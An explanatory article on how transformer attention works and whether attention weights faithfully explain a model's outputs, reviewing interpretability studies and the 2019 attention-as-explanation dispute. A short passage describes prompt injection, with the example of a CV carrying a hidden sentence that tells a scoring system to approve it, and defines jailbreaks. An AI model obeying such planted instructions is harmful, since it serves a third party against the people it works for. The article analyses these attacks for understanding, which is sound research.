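# Attention weights in transformer models: what they show about the causes of an output, and whether attackers can steer them

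## How attention works in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and computes a vector of numbers for each position, which depends on the other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. Attention lets each position draw on other positions in proportion to a set of weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Earlier systems used attention inside recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, but the transformer uses attention without recurrence.

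Attention weights are easy to extract from a model and draw as a heat map over words, and people often read them as a record of what drove the output. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and their appendix shows heads whose behaviour seemed to follow the structure of sentences. In discussions of security, people make the related claim that attackers succeed against language models by drawing attention to words of their choosing. Both claims depend on details that a heat map doesn't show.

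### Tokens, hidden states and the running sum

Before a model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The English–German model of 2017 had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has about 160,000, according to its model card. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector called an embedding, which has 512 entries in the 2017 base model and 7,168 in Kimi K3. The attention formula ignores word order, so the 2017 design adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

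The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing that vector. After any layer, the vector at a position (its hidden state) is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. What a layer writes stays in the sum unless another layer cancels it.

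Not all transformers still use the plain sum. Kimi K3 has a component named Attention Residuals, which retrieves representations "across depth rather than accumulating them uniformly" (Kimi, 2026, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*). The model's 93 layers are divided into eight blocks, and at each step a learned query sets the weights for a mix of the embedding, the summaries of finished blocks and the partial sum of the current block, at most nine vectors in all (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). These are a kind of attention weight, but they range over layers, so they don't directly show which words mattered.

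### Queries, keys and values

Inside an attention part, the model multiplies each position's hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The names suggest a database, where a query finds the matching key and returns the value stored under it. In a transformer the match is a matter of degree. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the first position receives a blend of all the values in which the better matches weigh more. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

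Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, so QKᵀ contains every dot product of a query with a key. Dividing each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, gives an attention score. The softmax function turns a row of scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

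Dividing by √d_k makes the attention weights less concentrated on a few keys. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then has variance 1, and the dot product adds up d_k of them, so its variance is d_k and its standard deviation is √d_k. The 2017 model had a d_k of 64, so the raw dot products for two keys could easily differ by 8. Softmax would turn that difference into a ratio of e⁸ between their weights, about 3,000 to 1. After the division, the difference is 1 and the ratio is about 2.7 to 1.

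When one token gets nearly all the weight, training becomes harder because small changes in the scores hardly change the weights, so the training procedure gets almost no signal about how to improve the scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why, for long keys, unscaled dot products had done worse than an older form of attention that computes its scores with a small neural network.

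### A worked example

This example follows a single attention computation at the last token of a three-token text. The vectors have two entries each, so d_k = 2, and the query at the last position is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.77 | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.19 | (0, 2) |
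| 3 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | (1, 1) |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 22.03, gives the weights. The printed weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The output is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its weight, which is about (0.12, 0.42) using the unrounded weights. Without the division by √2, the weights would have been 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which is noticeably more lopsided even though these vectors have only two entries.

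If we replace the third token with one whose key is (2, 2), its dot product with the query rises from 0 to 4, and its score from 0 to 2.83. The weights become 0.45, 0.11 and 0.45. Token 1 loses more than two fifths of its weight even though its key, its score and the query haven't changed. The weights must add up to one, so when one token's weight rises, the others shrink in proportion, and token 1 still has about four times the weight of token 2. If the weight on one passage rises during an attack and the weight on the rest of the prompt falls in the same head, it would be a mistake to count these as two findings.

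Each weight is also relative. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave every weight unchanged, so a weight of 0.77 shows that token 1's key matched the query better than the other keys did, but not whether it matched well. Softmax weights always sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful. In that case, the weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

### Heads, the mask and the next token

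A real layer runs several such computations in parallel. Each one is called a head and has its own query, key and value matrices, and so its own attention weights. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 entries. Vaswani and colleagues said they used several heads because a single head has to average, so it cannot follow, say, the subject of a verb and the previous word at the same time without blurring them. They described the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one more matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding each head's result to the residual stream independently.

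An attention head's computation can be split into two parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from. The value and output matrices determine what information it takes from those positions and how that information changes the residual stream. An attention heat map shows only the first part, which is one reason a position can have a large weight but contribute little.

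Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those positions get weights of zero, and the remaining weights still add up to one. In a three-token text, the first position has one weight, which is always 1. The second position has two weights, and the third has three, as in the table above.

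After attention, a small feed-forward network takes in one hidden state and produces a vector to add to it. In the 2017 model, it expands the 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and reduces the result back to 512. It applies the same operation to each position separately, so its output for token 5 depends only on the hidden state at token 5. The network can transform what attention has brought to a position, and much of the model's computation may well happen in this step, but it cannot move information between positions.

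In a standard transformer, attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position. It multiplies that state by a matrix with one row or column per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. A softmax, separate from the one that produces attention weights, turns the scores into probabilities. A program then picks either the most probable token or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An earlier token can affect the choice only if information about it reaches the last position through attention, either directly or through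 positions in between. This supports the idea that attention weights reveal what caused an output, but the number of weights makes them hard to interpret.

### Whose summary is "the attention"?

Every head in every layer has its own set of weights at every position. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) lists the dimensions of four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smaller ones have 28 layers with 16 heads each, and the largest has 48 layers with 32 heads each. Predicting a single token therefore involves 448 to 1,536 weight distributions at the last position alone. Kimi K3 has 2,304, from 24 softmax attention layers with 96 heads each. A hundred-token answer involves a hundred times as many distributions, not counting those within the prompt.

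There are too many of these to inspect individually, so anyone who reports a model's "attention" has chosen a layer, averaged over heads, taken a maximum, or kept only the heads that looked interesting. The resulting summary can show a pattern that no head has. Suppose one head has the weights from the example, 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05, and a second head has the same weights in reverse order. Their average is 0.41, 0.19 and 0.41, an even split between the first and third tokens, although each head strongly favours one of them. Two researchers could summarise the same run differently and disagree about which word the model attended to, without either making an arithmetic error.

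Some layers in recent architectures also move information between positions without softmax attention weights to inspect. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used public documentation of model releases to class 17 of the 27 architectures from 2026 as hybrids, compared with none of the six from 2022 and 2023. Some hybrids only alternate attention over the full text with attention over a nearby window, so every layer still produces weights over tokens. Others contain linear-attention or state-space layers, which compress the preceding text into a state of limited size and update it token by token. These layers carry context forward without softmax weights over individual past tokens.

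Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, so a heat map of its attention weights covers only about a quarter of the layers through which one token can affect another. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that its predecessor had softmax attention in every layer. In Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, a learned indexer in the 24 non-linear layers first selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). In a text of a million tokens, that is at most about one position in 500, and the attention weights don't show how the indexer selected them.

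Tan and colleagues compared eleven strong open-weight models in September 2026. All eleven keep some path for retrieving individual tokens, and only five have recurrent layers of the kind just described, so it would be wrong to conclude that softmax attention is disappearing. But the claim that attention is the only part that moves information now needs to be checked for each model.

### Changing an attention pattern

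Elhage and colleagues write a head's whole pattern of attention weights, leaving out the scaling, as softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), where x stands for the hidden states and W_Q and W_K are the learned query and key matrices. One can change the pattern by changing the input, which changes the hidden states, or by training the model further, which changes the matrices. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also edit the computation while it runs, without changing the text or the matrices. For example, they can overwrite attention weights or set chosen scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. In the worked example, setting token 1's score to minus infinity leaves token 2 with a weight of 0.80 and token 3 with 0.20.

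Changing the prompt, training the model further and editing attention weights directly differ in how well they test whether those weights cause an output. A new word in the prompt brings a new key, a new value and new input for every feed-forward layer above it. If the attention weights and the output both change, the change in the weights may have caused the change in the output, or both may follow from the new word. Further training has the same problem, since it usually alters much more than the query and key matrices. Editing the attention weights directly comes closest to a clean test, because everything else at that point in the computation stays the same.

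Outside attackers usually control only text. Two kinds of attack recur in the research on attention. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

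David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that attacks of this kind may never be fully preventable, because a language model has no built-in line between instructions and data and "there is only ever 'next token'". The attention formula partly supports this. Within a head, the same matrices produce every token's key and value, whether the token comes from the developer, the user or a third party's document, and the formula has no term for who wrote it. If a model treats the developer's words differently from a third party's, it has to infer the difference from the tokens and their positions, using what it learned in training.

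## What it would mean for attention to explain an output

Someone who asks what a model attended to may want to know how large an attention weight was, how much a position added to a head's output, or whether the model would have written something else without that position. The answers differ even in the three-token example above. A position's contribution is its weight times its value vector (ignoring the head's output matrix). With no token blocked, the head's output was (0.12, 0.42).

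| Token | Weight | Contribution | Head's output with the token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | (0.08, 0) | (0.20, 1.80) |
| 2 | 0.19 | (0, 0.37) | (0.15, 0.06) |
| 3 | 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.08, 0.39) |

Token 1 has four times the weight of token 2 but adds only about a fifth as much to the output. But blocking token 1 changes the output far more than blocking either of the other two tokens, because most of token 1's weight then moves to token 2, which has a large value.

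Influence concerns what the model finally writes, so suppose the layers above this head make it write "yes" if the second entry is above 1 and "no" otherwise. The model then writes "no", and only blocking token 1 would change that to "yes". Token 1 has the largest weight, a small contribution and a decisive influence. Most people who look at a heat map want to know the influence, but the map shows the weight.

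### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflated the two. They imagined a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. This map would help people make better decisions, because it looks sensible only when the answer is correct, but it would not show them how the model reached its answers. A faithful explanation may also be unconvincing, because a model may solve a problem in a way that no person would find intuitive, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

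Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ruled out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, including comparison with evidence that people have marked as relevant. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) show why this matters for attention. For language models that pick from a fixed set of answers, they trained a simple linear predictor to estimate, from attention weights, how much removing each passage would lower the probability of the model's answer. They then checked the predictor's top-ranked passage against human annotations. On 20 of 24 models, the predictor found human-marked evidence more often than the removal measurements it was trained to predict did. It could also find the evidence for the right answer when the model had given a wrong one.

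Attention weights that agree well with human annotations can help a reader locate relevant text and check an answer, which was Cheng and colleagues' aim. This agreement doesn't show whether the weights faithfully reflect why the model gave its answer. When the model answers wrongly, for example, a passage that supports the right answer can hardly be the full explanation.

### Faithfulness relative to an intervention

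"How the model actually produced its output" is still vague. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition in the literature, only tests with unstated assumptions. Tests of heat maps rested on the assumptions that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They also thought it unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. They called for judging faithfulness by degree instead.

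*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of faithfulness that allows for degrees. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. It must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for interventions of that kind. The claim "the attention weights explain this answer" is therefore incomplete. A complete claim would be that scores computed from the weights predict, to within 0.1, how far the answer's score before the softmax falls when we mask any one word. The same weights might pass this test and fail when we mask two words at once. Anyone can also make the test trivial by choosing a loose enough tolerance, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless it specifies both the interventions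 and the tolerance.

The condition about training is needed because a model's response to a kind of input it wasn't trained on may depend on arbitrary details of the training process. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, we replace it with a mask token and see how the prediction changes. Every measurement therefore depends on the model's prediction for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data for this task. The network's random starting values and training settings largely determine that prediction, so they also affect the explanation.

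In a trained model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the change. Hase and colleagues object only that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and this one partly reflects the random seed. Their remedy was to add a second copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. This training helped much more than the choice among the five ways of removing tokens that they compared. Madsen and colleagues built the remedy into their own language model, Steerling-8B, which is trained throughout to fill in masked text. Ordinary next-token training doesn't include masked text, so when we blank a word in an ordinary model, the result combines the effect of losing the word with the model's reaction to an unfamiliar gap.

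### What each measure holds fixed

The most direct way to measure a passage's influence on an output is to remove the passage and run the model again. The influence is the probability of the model's original answer with the full text minus its probability without the passage. Removing the passage can change every later hidden state, even though the remaining text is the same. Deleting the tokens outright also moves the tokens after them to new positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this shift by leaving the tokens in place and changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to them.

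A narrower intervention blocks only some connections, for example from the last position to one earlier passage. This leaves the text, the positions and the earlier hidden states unchanged, but later positions may already hold information from the blocked passage. In a text about Marie Curie, the hidden state at a later "she" may carry information about the name. Blocking the last position's attention to "Curie" might then change the answer little, even if deleting the name would change it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which blocks attention to a chosen stretch of text, ignores how that stretch affected the keys and values of later positions.

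Gradients measure how fast the output would change if we slightly changed the numbers that represent a token, which can be very different from the effect of removing the token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where x = 1 means that a feature is present and x = 0 that it is absent. Removing the feature lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, because the curve has almost levelled off there. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 1 recovers the 0.993, but for real text someone has to choose where that path starts.

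Unsurprisingly, the measures disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that when methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. This goes a little too far, since in their own example a small gradient alongside a large removal effect shows that the model's response has flattened out. Their point still matters for the 2019 experiments, which compared attention weights with gradients and the effects of removal. If those two measures don't match each other, a poor match between attention weights and either one is weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

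### Two sentences that each suffice

Suppose a prompt gives the date of a meeting in two sentences and asks for the date. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the answer, so a measure that removes one sentence at a time gives both an influence of zero, although the model may well have taken the date from the prompt. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a philosophical example of this problem to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither did.

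Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, took questions about long documents that four models had answered correctly and whose answers appeared in more than one place. When they masked only the location that a benchmark listed as the evidence, 76 to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy they had found, 20 to 53% did. For 41 to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, masking one location would have suggested that the answer didn't need the fact, while masking all the copies showed that it did. The effect is large, though the samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model. About a fifth of the questions in one benchmark had answers in more than one place, or nearly a third after a correction based on human review.

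Masking every copy of the fact shows that the answer depends on the fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model used. No combination of masks on the text would show that. Masking also can't show whether the model combined both copies or would have used one only if the other were absent. Mueller describes the second kind of backup among attention heads, where one head takes over after researchers disable another. He adds that nobody had yet shown groups of components in a large language model that are each sufficient for an effect at the same time. Contributions might help because we can compute them from the original run, with both copies in place.

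*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing a passage can reveal where a model's claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removal scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. A model that loses one source can often produce the same claim from another source or from what it learned in training, so removing a passage often has little effect, even if the model relied on it.

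More elaborate measures each divide the credit differently. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. When Yuan and colleagues included copies, it gave the benchmark's evidence about a third of its usual score. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that credits a passage only with what the rest of the prompt could not supply, so duplicates get little. Each rule is defensible, but they describe different things. If a head splits its attention evenly between two copies, its weights poorly predict the effect of removing one copy but may accurately predict the effect of removing both.

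### When removal breaks the sentence

Removing "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves the broken sentence "It's a ." In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) consider a hypothetical model that rates reviews as positive or negative and calls all broken sentences negative. In a positive review, many words would seem important, since removing any of them would break the sentence and flip the rating. In a negative review, no word would seem to matter. Neither result would reflect the sentiment the words express.

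Their alternative is to replace the word with others that a language model rates as likely in that place, and to average the predictions. For "forced" in the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the substitutes "beautiful" and "wonderful" made the classifier's prediction positive, while "old" and "cold" left it negative. Averaged over the substitutes, "forced" mattered a good deal, although deleting it had suggested otherwise. The correlation between the results of replacement and deletion was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging grammar. The low correlation for grammar makes sense, because deleting a word tends to change whether a sentence is grammatical.

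Replacement words can be fluent but make no sense for the task. Replacement also measures the effect of having this word instead of a typical one, which is not quite the effect of having it at all. Removing text can also mislead for reasons other than broken grammar. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* notes that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the answer whatever the documents contain, so the question can receive overwhelming credit. The answer does depend on the question, but knowing this doesn't help someone find the evidence behind the answer.

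### A token that matters by suppressing another

In the example at the start of this section, token 1 determines whether the model writes "yes" or "no", though its value adds almost nothing to the head's output. If we change that value from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1), the second entry of the output rises only from 0.42 to 0.50, and the model still writes "no". If we change its key to (0, 2), which matches the query badly, token 2 gets most of the weight, the second entry rises to 1.51, and the model writes "yes". Token 1 mattered because it kept weight away from token 2. The heat map correctly singles it out, but a reader would naturally and wrongly infer that the model used what token 1 contains.

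The same ambiguity affects claims about attacks. When an attacker's text has a large weight, the head may be drawing on its content, or the text may mainly be reducing the weight on the developer's instructions. The weights alone don't show which is happening.

Showing that an attacker's text changes an attention weight, and that the weight affects the output, is not enough to show that the text affects the output. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived with no boulder. Similarly, a word in a model's input might shift an attention weight while also changing something else that cancels the shift's effect on the output.

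### One output or a general habit

All of this concerns explanations of a single output, which *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) calls local explanations. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. For example, studies of the language model BERT found heads that tend to attend from a verb to its object, such as from "baked" to "cake". Bibal and colleagues accept this as a global explanation, but note that it doesn't explain a particular decision. A head may link verbs to their objects in thousands of sentences and still make no difference to one answer, perhaps because another head supplies the same information.

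Generalising from a single output is risky. If disabling an attention head changes the answer to one prompt, the head affected that answer, but it may usually do something else. Mueller recommends varied data for this reason. On a narrow set of questions about countries, a component that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might have nearly the same effect on the answers, and telling them apart would require a wider range of text.

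## The dispute over whether attention is explanation

Before 2019, many papers presented attention weights as an explanation of a model's output without testing whether they were one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested it. They wanted to know whether the weights are faithful, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Consistency: if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
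2. Exclusivity: if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In commonly used models, neither of these holds reliably.
4. Attention weights in those models therefore don't provide a meaningful explanation.

The labels "consistency" and "exclusivity" follow *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply published later that year. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the experiments on consistency convincing but objected to those on exclusivity. Later researchers have questioned the consistency premise too. A narrower point has held up best, which is that once a network has mixed information from the words of a text, a weight on a position is no longer simply a weight on the word at that position.

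### One attention layer over a recurrent network

None of the models in this exchange was a transformer. Jain and Wallace mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of weights, with no heads or layers to choose among. For comparison, they also trained models in which each word's hidden state depends on that word alone.

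The experiments covered seven binary classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, hockey posts from baseball posts, and the hospital notes of patients with diabetes from other notes. In four more tasks, the model answered questions about a news article or a short artificial story. The last task was natural language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average text lengths ranged from 8 words to about 2,200. The main results are for additive attention, the older form that computes scores with a small neural network, but scaled dot-product attention gave similar results.

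### Consistency with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (computed with the attention weights held fixed) and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. For each measure, they ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by that measure, then computed the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. Ignoring ties, this is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

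The table gives the average correlations for some of the tasks. Where a cell has a range, the averages differed between classes.

| Task | Weights and gradients, recurrent encoder | Weights and gradients, encoder without context | Weights and leaving one word out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
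| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across the seven classification tasks, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.65 to 0.81 for the encoder without context. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the difference. In such a network, any word in the text can influence the hidden state at "waste", but a heat map presents the weight on that state as a weight on the word itself.

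Many words in a long text hardly matter, and their order in any ranking is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation between attention and other measures. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but doubted that it explained their results. Noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leaving words out, yet those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, except in natural language inference. Noise should also have affected the encoder without context. Jain and Wallace allowed that attention might agree with the other measures about the few most important words, which are what most readers of a heat map care about.

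A more serious objection is that other measures of importance also disagree with one another. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with five newer attribution methods on a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, the study combined the attention weights from all layers into one score per word. It excluded closely related pairs of methods when averaging the agreement between methods.

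| Model | Average correlation among the attribution methods | Average correlation of attention with those methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Neely and colleagues concluded that nobody should judge an explanation by its agreement with other explanations. This seems right for the transformer, where attention agreed with the attribution methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. Anyone who rejects attention for its low correlation with those methods would have to reject them too. The objection is weaker for the recurrent model, because the other methods agreed with one another fairly well and attention was the outlier. Jain and Wallace tested recurrent models, and their finding still holds for them, although it doesn't show whether attention or the other methods are right when they disagree.

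Rank correlation can also be low when two explanations look alike. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows heat maps from several methods for one sentence from a film review. The maps highlight roughly the same words, including "technically" in nearly all of them, but the average correlation between the rankings is 0.01. The unimportant words make up most of each ranking, and the methods order them differently.

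The amount of disagreement varies with the model and the task. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that for a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, 10 of 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Its results suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model. Attention and attribution can also agree. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that in summarising news articles, attention and the attribution method DeepLIFT had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.64, the highest of any pair, though Spearman correlations usually come out higher than Kendall's.

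Neely and colleagues proposed two alternatives to using agreement as a test. In 2021, they recommended diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022, they suggested having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use in question. This would test plausibility, not the faithfulness that Jain and Wallace were asking about.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a negative film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model's prediction was 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the attention heat map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then found a very different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" but gave the same prediction with the rest of the model unchanged. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either heat map as the reason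 for it would be misleading.

They tested this more widely in two ways. First, they randomly shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This was 0.006 for the film review, and shuffling also made little difference in many other texts, even though one word had originally received a large weight. Second, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The search often came close to the maximum possible difference, which is about 0.69 on the measure they used.

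Different attention weights that produce the same prediction are easy to find, partly because of how the final layer works. For a task with two classes, it multiplies the weighted sum of hidden states by a vector of learned numbers and converts the result into a probability. This is equivalent to giving each hidden state a score and averaging the scores using the attention weights. A prediction of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6. Suppose the hidden states for four words have scores of −9.2, −4.6, −4.6 and 0. Putting all the weight on the second word gives an average of −4.6, and so does splitting it evenly between the first and the fourth, so the prediction is the same.

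This works for any text because the average always lies between the lowest and the highest score. We can therefore reproduce it exactly by weighting at most two words, one scoring at or below the average and one at or above it. In a text of more than two words, some other set of weights will thus almost always give the same prediction, so a classifier of this kind cannot satisfy the exclusivity premise taken literally. The experiments can still show how different the alternative weights can be, and how often an arbitrary change makes no difference.

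This makes the shuffling test more informative. If the hidden states had very different scores, shuffling the weights would usually change the average. When shuffling hardly changes the prediction, most of the states probably already point to the same answer, although a probability near 0 or 1 also moves little when the average shifts. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of an LSTM are very similar to one another, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) report in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained the network to make the states more diverse, removing highly weighted states changed its decisions more easily.

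Jain and Wallace found a clear exception in the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the original ones. They attributed this to a few words that strongly indicate diabetes. The averaging argument fits this explanation, because if only a few states have high scores, any weights that give a high average must put weight on some of them. So attention weights can constrain the explanation of a prediction when the evidence is in a few places, but much less when the network has spread it across the text.

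### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections to the exclusivity experiments. The first is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text and never showed that any trained model would produce the weights they found. The second is that an explanation does not have to be the only one. Attention might provide "an" explanation without providing "the" explanation, and it is unsurprising that other combinations of weights work when an average film review has 179 weights and the model predicts only one number.

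The first objection matters if someone wants to know whether another model could reach the same predictions by attending to other words, because overwriting this model's weights can't show that. It matters less if they want to know whether this model needed these particular weights to make this prediction, since overwriting them is a reasonable way to find out. Grimsley and colleagues went further than Wiegreffe and Pinter by arguing, as Bibal and colleagues report, that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. This seems too strong, because overwriting the weights comes close to isolating that link.

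The second objection depends on what people want from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of others doesn't count against it. They granted that exclusivity, the requirement that an explanation be the only one, is well defined for someone who wants to understand how the whole model relates its inputs to its outputs.

They also proposed their own tests and ran them on the classification tasks. To see whether a model needs attention at all, they trained it with all attention weights fixed to be equal. To see whether learned attention weights pick out useful words, they fed those weights into a simpler model that looks at each word separately, and trained that model to classify the texts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.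 A perfect score is 1.

| Data set | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simpler model, guided by learned weights | Simpler model, guided by adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
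| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

On AG News, where the model tells business news from world news, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped that data set and the sports posts from their other tests. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's evidence, since shuffling weights that the model doesn't need will have little effect. But a reader looking at a heat map for a news article would still be misled, and would need to run the equal-weights test to find out.

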